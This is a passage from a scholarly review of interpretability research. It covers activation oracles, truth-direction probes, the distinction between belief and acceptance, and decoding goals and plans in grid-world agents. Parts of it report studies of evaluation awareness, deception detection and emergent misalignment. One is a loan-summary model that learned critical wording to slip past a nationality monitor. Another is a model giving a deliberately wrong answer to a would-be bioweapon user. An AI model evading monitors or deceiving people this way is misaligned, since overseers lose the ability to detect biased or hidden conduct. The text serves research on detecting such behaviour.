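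These are successes, but at 21% accuracy the oracle missed the secret about four times in five. The researchers also wrote two questions for each test and reported the results for the one that worked better on separate examples. An interpreter who doesn't know the secret can't tell which question would have found it.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too general to check. An answer like "The model is thinking about how to respond" is hard to refute. Asking the same question several times, and keeping an answer only when most of the repeats agree, removes some invented answers but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

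An oracle may also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present from whether the oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing it, just as a model's denial was weak evidence in the experiments with injected thoughts.

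Newer oracles receive more information. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that inserts activations from every layer of the model under study into its own matching layers, whereas Karvonen and colleagues mostly used a single layer halfway through the model. Reading every layer should help when information is spread across layers, as in the random-bits network, but it also gives the oracle more scattered pieces to combine on its own.

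Researchers already use oracles to ask about beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test of whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. The researchers asked an oracle this question with the two options in both orders, because language models can favour whichever option comes last. They then compared the oracle's scores for the words "evaluation" and "deployment". The difference shows which answer the oracle scores higher, not the tested model's credence that it is being evaluated, so recording it as that credence would be a mistake.

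Of these methods, oracles come closest to producing the kind of thought log Chalmers wanted, because their answers are sentences and can mention goals and beliefs. But someone has to choose the questions. A developer who asks whether a model thinks it is being tested won't find out that it has misread the user's deadline. If she asks only what the model is thinking, she may get an answer too general to check.

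An oracle's words for attitudes, such as "believes" or "supposes", are less reliable than its words for subject matter. Karvonen and colleagues could train an oracle on a model's instructions because they had written records of them. No similar record exists of what a model believes, wants or merely supposes. An oracle could therefore report that the emergency-services system believes an earthquake has struck when the system is only supposing it. To test for that mistake, researchers would need pairs of cases in which a model represents the same earthquake, believing it has struck in one and only supposing so in the other.

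## When a decoded state counts as a belief

A state that carries the information that an earthquake has struck may be a belief, a supposition or neither. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions for deciding whether such a state is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The conditions apply to what they call an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and then uses that mark to produce text. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

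They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring a person's credences don't suit a language model. One way is to pay the person for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a credence of x earns 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is 0.7, announcing 0.7 earns her 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars on average, while announcing 0.9 earns her 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. Her average earnings are highest when she announces her real credence. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money. Smolin and Wilder have since found that hypothetical bets are still informative, but their method doesn't identify the internal state behind the answers.

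### The four conditions

To meet the accuracy condition, the decoded beliefs should be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. A state that tracks what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly consistent, but it would mark "A detective named Holmes lived in Baker Street" as true, and it wouldn't help explain how the model answers questions about the real London.

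Coherence is partly a matter of logic and probability. If a probe reads a credence of 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.6 for "Paris is not in France", the readings are incoherent because they add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The readings should also stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, for example from "the cup is to the right of the dog" to "the dog is to the left of the cup", and they should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Some early probes failed this condition because adding "not" to a sentence made their readings unreliable.

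A state that separates true from false sentences about cities, but not about the sizes of numbers, fails the uniformity condition. So does a state that encodes truth along the same direction in the activations for both subjects but reverses the direction for one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the interpreter's convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject without first finding out how it encodes truth for that subject.

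Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. A state can accurately distinguish true statements from false ones without affecting what the model does. To rule this out, researchers intervene on the state and see whether the output changes appropriately.

The appropriate change is harder to specify for a belief than for a point of grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's other attitudes. For example, a model that wants to deceive its users needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will use them to write different sentences.

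None of the conditions is enough by itself. Researchers can label statements as true or false only when the facts are settled, and in those cases many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe could detect one of these properties instead and still pass every test of accuracy. Testing for coherence doesn't rule them all out either, because truth within a consistent piece of fiction follows the same logical rules as truth in the world.

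### Charity in the training labels

When researchers train a probe on sentences labelled true or false, they assume that the model mostly believes the true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this assumption with the Principle of Charity, especially Davidson's version, in which an interpreter must begin by assuming that her subject has true beliefs.

They also considered requiring decoded beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, which is closer to Lewis's version. They rejected this because nobody knows which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. They made an exception for models trained on specially chosen text. A model trained only on books from before 1880 ought to believe that the luminiferous aether carries light. A researcher who labelled that claim false would be training the probe to report the model's beliefs incorrectly.

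The assumption also makes false beliefs hard to detect. If a probe marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, the model may share this common mistake, or the probe may have misread the model. The accuracy condition counts the result against the probe in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest first showing that a method works on true beliefs, then using it to look for false ones. That will work if a model represents its false beliefs in the same way as its true ones.

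### The search for a direction of truth

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations as it processed statements such as "Penguins can fly". The classifiers separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations, and tested the method on sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the classifiers on some other negated sentences.

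They also tested a 2022 method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to about 1. The method relies on coherence, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's relied on accuracy, and it also proved fragile when the wording changed.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked for a direction that would work on a wider range of sentences. They found a single linear direction that separated true from false statements across several topics and sentence structures, particularly in larger models. To test whether the models used this direction, they asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, shifted its activations from the true side to the false side, and measured how the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed. But their directions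 for affirmative and negated statements about cities seemed to differ, and one of their hypotheses was that models have several separate truth features.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the trouble with negation by proposing two directions. One separates true from false sentences in general. The other separates them in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. To see how a probe can confuse the two, let *t* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction encodes *t* and the second direction encodes *t* × *p*. In affirmative sentences these are the same number, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can rely on either. Suppose that it learns to compute

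score = t + 2 × (t × p)

"Paris is in France" gets 1 + 2 = 3, so the probe correctly marks it as true. "Paris is not in Australia" is also true, but it gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe wrongly marks it as false.

For simple sentences like these, *t* × *p* is the truth value the sentence would have without the word "not". The second direction may therefore reflect whether the city and the country belong together, before the model has processed the negation.

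Evidence from different layers of a network fits this explanation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and measured how often each probe ranked a true statement above a false one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked such statements almost perfectly from layer 4. On the negated versions, though, the probes at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

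At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional arrangement is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth.

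Even the later layers don't contain a direction that works for everything. Some of the statements tested require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about which of those statements were true, but in a different form. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

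This is evidence against uniformity, but not necessarily against belief. A person also needs time to decide whether a sentence about five cities is true, and may have no opinion when she first reads it. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could judge these statements correctly when they answered, so we can't tell whether the probes missed a belief or the models hadn't yet formed one.

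The direction also depends on what the model has to do. In some tests the researchers presented a statement alone, and in others they put "Is the following correct?" before it. For simple facts, the directions from the two conditions were almost at right angles. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the important difference was between merely processing a statement and assessing it. The question also helped probes generalize in some cases. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts without the question, but scored 0.96 on them with it. An interpreter who wants the most uniform reading should therefore ask the model to assess each statement, but she will then be measuring a judgment that the model might not have made unprompted.

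A model may have both general and specialised directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers trained a probe on all their domains at once, removed the direction it found from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They found five directions this way, each with high accuracy in every domain. They then looked for directions that only some domains shared, and finally for directions specific to one domain. So a probe that fails on a new subject may have picked up a specialised direction when a more general one was also available.

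### Testing all four conditions

Most of these experiments test one or two of the four conditions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads.

| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether probes separate true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Use | Whether moving activations along a probe's direction changes later behaviour | Reliable changes |
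| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Whether directions stay consistent across domains | Consistent after training on varied data |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing propositional attitudes to language models on some standard accounts of belief. One of these is a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does. Lewis's theory of causal roles is a more demanding form of functionalism.

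Coherence was the weakest of the four, and Poulis and colleagues' findings suggest a possible reason. If a model settles the truth of simple sentences in its early or middle layers and the truth of complicated ones later, a probe at any one layer will read some sentences before the model has settled whether they are true. The probe's readings for a sentence and for a combination containing it may therefore be inconsistent, even if the model's eventual judgments are not.

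The uniformity result is useful for applying one probe to many subjects, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a single representation of truth. Suppose that a model marks true and false sentences about cities as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false equations as (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two subjects use separate coordinates, yet a probe that adds the coordinates gives 1 for every truth and −1 for every falsehood. Training on varied data can produce a probe like this, which combines two representations that the model keeps separate. A better test of uniformity is to try the probe on a subject that its training data left out.

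*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides further evidence on use. It found that a model retracted a wrong answer only when a probe of its activations showed that it represented the answer as incorrect while writing. These momentary states often differed from what the model knew when asked simple factual questions. Shifting the state changed whether the model retracted its answer, and making it represent the answer as incorrect also made it more likely to try to check the answer. This effect is more like that of a belief than a change in the probability of the word "True" is, because doubting an answer is a reason to check it.

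A state that meets the four conditions may still not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust internal representations, but that nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They find suggestive but inconclusive evidence of such dispositions in games, where models seem to carry out plans. On their view, a system could represent an earthquake accurately and coherently but have no beliefs, because it has no goals for the representation to serve.

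### Playing Darwin

Feng and colleagues' probes could read the facts in a passage but couldn't show whether the model believed them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes to investigate what happens when a model plays a character with false beliefs. For example, a model asked to play Charles Darwin will say that the aether carries light.

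The experiment used ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past, with two sets of 120 false claims for each. The character would probably have accepted the claims in the first set, such as the claim about the aether, but would have known that those in the second set, which covered the same topics, were false. If a probe gave higher scores to both sets when the model took on the character, the model might only be distinguishing true claims from false ones less well. Higher scores for the first set alone would suggest that it had adopted the character's view of the world.

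The researchers induced the characters by describing them in the prompt, giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or training it on 300 answers written in character. They also used a more thorough method, *open character training*, which starts from a short document describing the character's voice and worldview. The model first learns to prefer answers that fit the document, then trains on descriptions of itself written in character. For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

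They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They also tested behaviour by putting a false claim into the model's side of a conversation and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
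|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe score is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, but the behavioural results cover a wider range of false statements.

The model trained on answers in character gave the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. Yet the training hardly raised the scores of false claims that the character believed. These ended up at 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character would also have accepted. Most of that 0.43 was there before the training, perhaps because claims that educated people once believed sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods.

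The character still made some difference. When the model took on the role, scores fell less for claims the character would have accepted than for claims it would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters, with both prompting and training on answers. The behavioural tests showed the same pattern. After training on answers in character, the model defended 14% of the false claims its character believed but only 0.5% of those its character would have rejected. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role.

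The probes and the behaviour agreed only weakly on individual claims. The model defended about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how likely or coherent a claim is, rather than whether the model believes it. The challenge is also a crude measure, because it offers no evidence against the claim, and when the researchers used it on true statements the misaligned Llama model had made, the model gave up most of them.

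The researchers report that open character training had a deeper effect, also lowering the probe's scores for modern truths that the character's contemporaries rejected. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But the probe's scores fell only when the researchers trained a new probe on the changed model, not when they used the original probe.

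It isn't obvious whether to trust the original probe or a new one. Training can rotate the direction that separates truths from falsehoods, so the original probe may give wrong results for the new model. But fitting a new probe to true and false labels relies on Charity again. Suppose training had reversed all of a model's beliefs. A new probe would learn the reversed direction, give high scores to the truths as before, and show no change. This matters less for emergent misalignment, because the original probe showed rises at least as large as the new probes did.

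### Truth directions that shift during a conversation

In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, a model could play a role without much change in what the probe classified as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in longer conversations. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained probes to separate the factual answer from the other one.

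The researchers first tested the probe by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, so it apparently detected the expected answer rather than the true one. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a direction that still tracked the facts when the expected answers were reversed.

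Even with this improved direction, the readings could change over a conversation. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a language model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's answers changed too. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, while it still got 95% of general factual questions right.

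The readings changed in much the same way whether the model had written its own side of the conversation or was only continuing a script by another model. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. They changed little in response to a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adjusts its representations to fit the role it is playing, and they resist describing the change as a new belief.

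Burns and colleagues' method, which needs no labels, did no better. It usually performed worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and it wasn't always reliable on general questions. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, so probes that work on small models may be less dependable on large ones.

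Several differences between the two studies could explain why only one found a reversal. Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the model seemed to have argued for the claims at length, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly described a character and let the model infer the character's opinions. The studies also used different models. The position of the claims is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results didn't change much when they moved the claims from the user's side of the conversation to the model's. The subject may also matter, since whether a language model is conscious is much less settled than whether there is an aether. Researchers could make a direct comparison by having one model play Darwin through a long discussion of the aether and reading the probe after every turn.

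Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether belief requires stability over time. If it does, the reversals count against calling this state a belief, at least for the topic under discussion. But beliefs should change when someone gets new evidence, so stability alone can't be the test. The chakra conversation contained assertions but no good evidence. The readings shifted partly back when the researchers appended an exchange in which the model criticised what it had said.

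### Belief and acceptance

A pharmacist may treat every unlabelled bottle as poison even if she thinks most of them contain water. Philosophers call her attitude *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as true when deciding what to do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take the idea from Michael Bratman and argue that current probes can't show whether a language model believes a claim or only accepts it.

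They argue that acceptance can meet the same conditions as belief. It influences what the subject does, it can occur in many domains, and it has to be fairly coherent, since the pharmacist can't treat one bottle as both poison and water. It can also be accurate, if what she accepts is usually true. But a belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on the practical stakes. If the pharmacist only needed a bottle to prop open a door, she would stop treating this one as poison, although she had learned nothing new about it.

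Friedman and Duede conclude that identifying features of a mind may require observing behaviour in many settings, with varying evidence and stakes. They want researchers to combine internal methods, such as probes, with severe tests of behaviour, and they say that designing a dataset that would let a probe detect the difference is itself a research task.

Mendozza and Søgaard's results don't show whether the decoded state is a belief or an acceptance. Moving an activation along a probe's direction would change behaviour in either case. Accuracy on settled facts doesn't distinguish the two either, because a model would normally both believe and accept that Paris is in France.

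Sturgeon and colleagues' results partly answer Friedman and Duede's objection. Their model asserted the character's claims and even reasoned from some of them, but the probe scored those claims well below accepted truths. So a probe can sometimes separate what a model says in a role from what it represents as true in general. The objection is stronger against the probes in Lampinen and colleagues' study, where the readings for the topic of conversation changed with the role and changed back when the role did, as we would expect of an acceptance. But neither study varied the evidence for a claim and the stakes separately, so neither can show which attitude its probe detects.

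Friedman and Duede point out a third possibility, which is that a subject's beliefs may be fragmented, as Lewis's were about Nassau Street. A belief that is active in only some contexts is easy to mistake for an acceptance. How the subject responds to evidence should help to tell them apart. If someone shows Lewis a map, the relevant fragment should change, whereas the pharmacist can learn that nine out of ten unlabelled bottles hold water and still treat them all as poison.

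### An experiment to tell them apart

Suppose a language model manages a warehouse and has to decide how to move an unlabelled drum. Researchers tell it that either nine in ten or one in ten similar drums contained acid. They also tell it either that a worker will carry the drum with bare hands or that a machine will move it and a spill would cost little to clean up. They then read the model's activations for the claim that the drum contains acid.

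| Drums with acid | Stakes | Sensible decision | Reading if the state is belief | Reading if it is acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | High | Treat as acid | High | High |
| 9 in 10 | Low | Treat as acid | High | High |
| 1 in 10 | High | Treat as acid | Low | High |
| 1 in 10 | Low | Treat as harmless | Low | Low |

Only the third case distinguishes the two attitudes. A set of true and false statements about cities contains no such case, so a probe trained and tested on those statements could be detecting either attitude.

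The researchers would still need to check the readings, because a probe might respond to the words "nine in ten" without detecting any attitude to the claim. They could present the evidence in other ways, such as a smell, a delivery note or a colleague's remark. They could also raise the reading in the third case and ask the model how many drums of acid to list in the inventory. The number should rise if the state is a belief, but not if it is an acceptance that concerns only how to handle the drum.

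Smolin and Wilder's prompts would be an easy place to start, since they already vary the stakes while keeping the evidence about a patient the same. If a probe measures the model's belief that the patient is ill, its output should stay the same when the screening threshold rises from 10% to 20%, even if the model's decision changes.

Probes could also be compared on models with implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on documents claiming that cakes need 450°F, and trained others to play along with the claim. Both kinds can repeat the claim when instructed to pretend, but only the models trained on documents repeat it without that instruction. If a probe gave the same reading for both kinds while the instruction was present, it would be detecting that they treat the claim as true. If the readings differed, the probe might be detecting belief, and researchers could then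 try it on claims that nobody had implanted.

This design partly satisfies Friedman and Duede, because the researchers rely on behaviour to establish which models believe the claim and which only act on it. Once a probe has passed such a test, though, it could be useful when a model would behave the same with or without the belief. In the third warehouse case, the model tells the worker to wear gloves whether it believes the drum contains acid or is only being careful.

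## Inferring goals, and beliefs and goals together

Suppose a probe shows that the warehouse model believes an unlabelled drum probably holds water. The model still tells the worker to wear gloves. It may want to protect the worker, or to protect the company from a lawsuit. The probe gives the same reading either way.

### Why goals are harder to find than beliefs

Researchers can train a truth probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" because they know these are true and can assume that the model believes them too. They have no equivalent list of the model's goals. To label "The worker's hands stay unharmed" as one of those goals, they would already have to know what the model's goals are.

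Watching what a model does helps researchers infer its goals only if they know what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. We can safely assume some of what animals want. A dog wants food, so if it leaves a sausage alone, it probably believes someone is watching. With a language model, we are often unsure about both beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Animals were shaped by a process that selects for fitness, but they don't think about fitness.

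Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception because detecting it could be critical for preventing harm from advanced AI systems. Such deception is hard to identify because a deceiver tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so an interpreter has to know both what a model believes and what it wants. In one test, a model was told that a user would succeed in building a biological weapon if it answered a question about viruses correctly, and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to mislead a dangerous user. But it frequently went on to explain that the answer was meant to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to compromise between refusing and following the single-letter instruction. They allow that it may instead have wanted to deceive the user and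 failed to conceal this.

A false statement is also not deceptive if the speaker believes it. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini said that it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was better described as honest.

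Even behaviour that reliably misleads someone may have no goal behind it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been trying to hide something, or it may only have acquired a reflex for describing certain people harshly. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but both would produce the same summaries.

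Researchers can tell them apart by changing what the other party believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet. If it whines the same way at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it has more likely learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, researchers could tell the loan model that nobody would read its summaries and see whether the harsh language disappeared.

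Chatbots make this harder because everything they do is a statement. When a person says one thing and does another, we usually trust the action. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements to compare, and it isn't obvious which to trust. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that use tools or write software may be easier to interpret, because their actions can conflict with what they say.

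### What a decoded credence adds

Karl's umbrella shows how much a reading of someone's beliefs could tell us about his desires. Karl takes the umbrella when p × a > (1 − p) × b, where p is his credence in rain, a is the value of staying dry and b is the cost of carrying the umbrella for nothing. We can rearrange this as

a / b > (1 − p) / p

If a probe of Karl's brain reads 0.2, staying dry must matter to him more than 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as much as avoiding the trouble of carrying the umbrella. If it reads 0.5, staying dry need only matter more than avoiding that trouble. He left the umbrella at home after the forecast of clear skies, which puts an upper limit on the ratio. If he began at 0.2, his credence had fallen to one ninth, so the ratio must be below 8. If he began at 0.5, it had fallen to one third, so the ratio must be below 2. A trustworthy reading of p would rule out one of the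 two interpretations.

Trusting the reading requires several assumptions, the first being that the number is on the right scale. A probe trained on labelled sentences estimates the probability that a sentence is true, given the activations. If the activations are hard to read, its output may move towards 0.5 however certain the subject is. Misreading 0.2 as 0.3 would lower the minimum ratio from 4 to about 2.3.

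The probe must also have found the state that Karl uses to decide, as it is when he decides. That state must be a belief, not an acceptance. If Karl treats rain as likely because he hates getting wet, the number already reflects some of that dislike, and an interpreter who took it for his credence would underestimate how much he minds getting wet. Finally, Karl has to choose more or less as decision theory recommends, because someone who takes an umbrella out of habit reveals nothing about the ratio.

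Two studies have tried to infer a language model's beliefs and goals together, using small worlds where researchers could check many of these assumptions.

### Finding a way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing walls, open squares, the model's own position and a goal square. The model had to reach the goal by moving one square at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open fields to mazes.

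The researchers note that an experimenter who can design new environments at will can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. But the proof of this assumes that the agent sees everything, chooses optimally and adapts perfectly to each new environment. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models, so they also looked inside the model.

Its behaviour mostly fitted the goal it was given. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

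Keys made the model's behaviour harder to interpret. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On another map, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same map without a key.

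The model may have wanted the key, or it may have wanted only to reach the goal and believed that a key would help, as keys do in most games. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations from training, which is compatible with both explanations. More runs on the same maps wouldn't show which is right. A better test would be to tell the model explicitly that the key opens nothing, since that should remove a mistaken belief but leave a desire for keys in place.

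The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. Each probe received the activations from three tokens at the end of the prompt and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was in that square. Probes that were small neural networks were right about 70% of the time. Linear probes were right only 39.1% of the time on grids where the neural networks scored 75.7%. The reconstructed maps usually showed the goal in roughly the right place, but they also marked several squares around it as the goal and often missed walls.

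A blurred map might explain some of the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues tested this by working out the best moves on each reconstructed map and comparing them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. In these cases, the model may have been pursuing its goal sensibly with a mistaken idea of where things were.

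That percentage is hard to judge without knowing how often a wrong move would match the reconstructed map by luck. When the goal is diagonally ahead in an open space, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random move would be right half the time. The model's moves also fitted the real map better than the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%). If the model had relied only on what the probes recovered, we would expect the opposite, so it probably had information that the probes missed.

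### Decoding the next moves

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. Their decoder predicted each move without using its other predictions, so it couldn't extend one correct prediction into a plausible route by continuing in the same direction. They measured how often the first N predictions were all correct. Choosing at random among four directions would succeed with probability 0.25ᴺ, which is 25% for one move and about 0.1% for five.

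The best decoder correctly predicted the first move 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. The later activations were also better for predicting sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier ones were better for longer sequences. From the earlier activations, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time and the first seven 3.8% of the time. The accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the general layout towards its next move.

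Random guessing is an easy standard to beat on long sequences, because routes aren't random. On a map with a long corridor, someone who always guessed five moves to the right would succeed far more than 0.1% of the time. A decoder could also work out a likely route from the positions of the model and the goal, even if the model hadn't planned one. The researchers checked for this by comparing decoders of different sizes. If the decoders were solving the maze themselves, the largest should have consistently done best, but it didn't. That is some evidence of a plan in the activations, though activations that encode only a rough direction might be enough to explain the longer predictions.

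When the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the model's choice of move changed only if they replaced activations at every layer at once. Replacing them at one layer, at the tokens used for probing, had no effect. So the decoded maps and plans carry information, but there is much less evidence about how the model uses them.

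### When beliefs and moves come apart

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, then estimated what the same model valued and asked whether its moves made sense given both its beliefs and its values. They used one 9 × 9 map with a key, a locked door and a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, the input showed the whole map and whether the model was carrying the key, but not its earlier moves.

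The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. To estimate its values, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from choices to the preferences that would explain them. They gave each state of the game a value V, a weighted sum of activations, and assumed that the probability of a move was proportional to e^V for the state it led to. They then adjusted the weights in this sum to make the model's actual moves as probable as possible.

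With both estimates, they could calculate how much value a move gave up. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.7 that the model believes it is in square A and 0.3 that it believes it is in square B. From A, going up leads to a state worth 4 and going left to one worth 1. From B, going up leads to a state worth 0 and going left to one worth 2.

Up: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

Left: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3

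If the model goes left, it loses 2.8 − 1.3 = 1.5 compared with the best move given its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues call this loss the *belief–action gap* and separate it from the loss due to uncertainty. A model that knew its position would go up from A and left from B, for an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, so the loss due to uncertainty is 3.4 − 2.8 = 0.6.

They measured everything twice, once when the model had to move immediately and once after it had reasoned. The probe and prediction scores are for states held out of training, and the last two rows are averages over all decisions.

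| Measurement | Chance | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: has the key | 50% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe: door is open | 50% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe: exact position | 2.6% | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe: position within one step | – | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Move predicted from fitted values | 25% | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Belief–action gap | – | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing its position and situation | – | 0.214 | 0.314 |

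After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, although the probes recovered less about its location. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning didn't help simply by making the model represent its surroundings more accurately.

The model may still have had information about its location when probe accuracy dropped. The probes read only the last three tokens before the move, but attention can still draw on the activations at the tokens of the map itself. By the end, the last few tokens may mainly carry the decision.

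The estimated values are a weaker part of the argument, because they predicted fewer than half of the model's moves after reasoning and just over a quarter before it. A move that seems to conflict with the model's values may therefore only mean that the estimate is wrong. In a separate experiment with a four-room map, fitting the same kind of value function to the best moves instead of the model's own raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations contained the information needed to rank the moves correctly, but the model's own choices were much less orderly.

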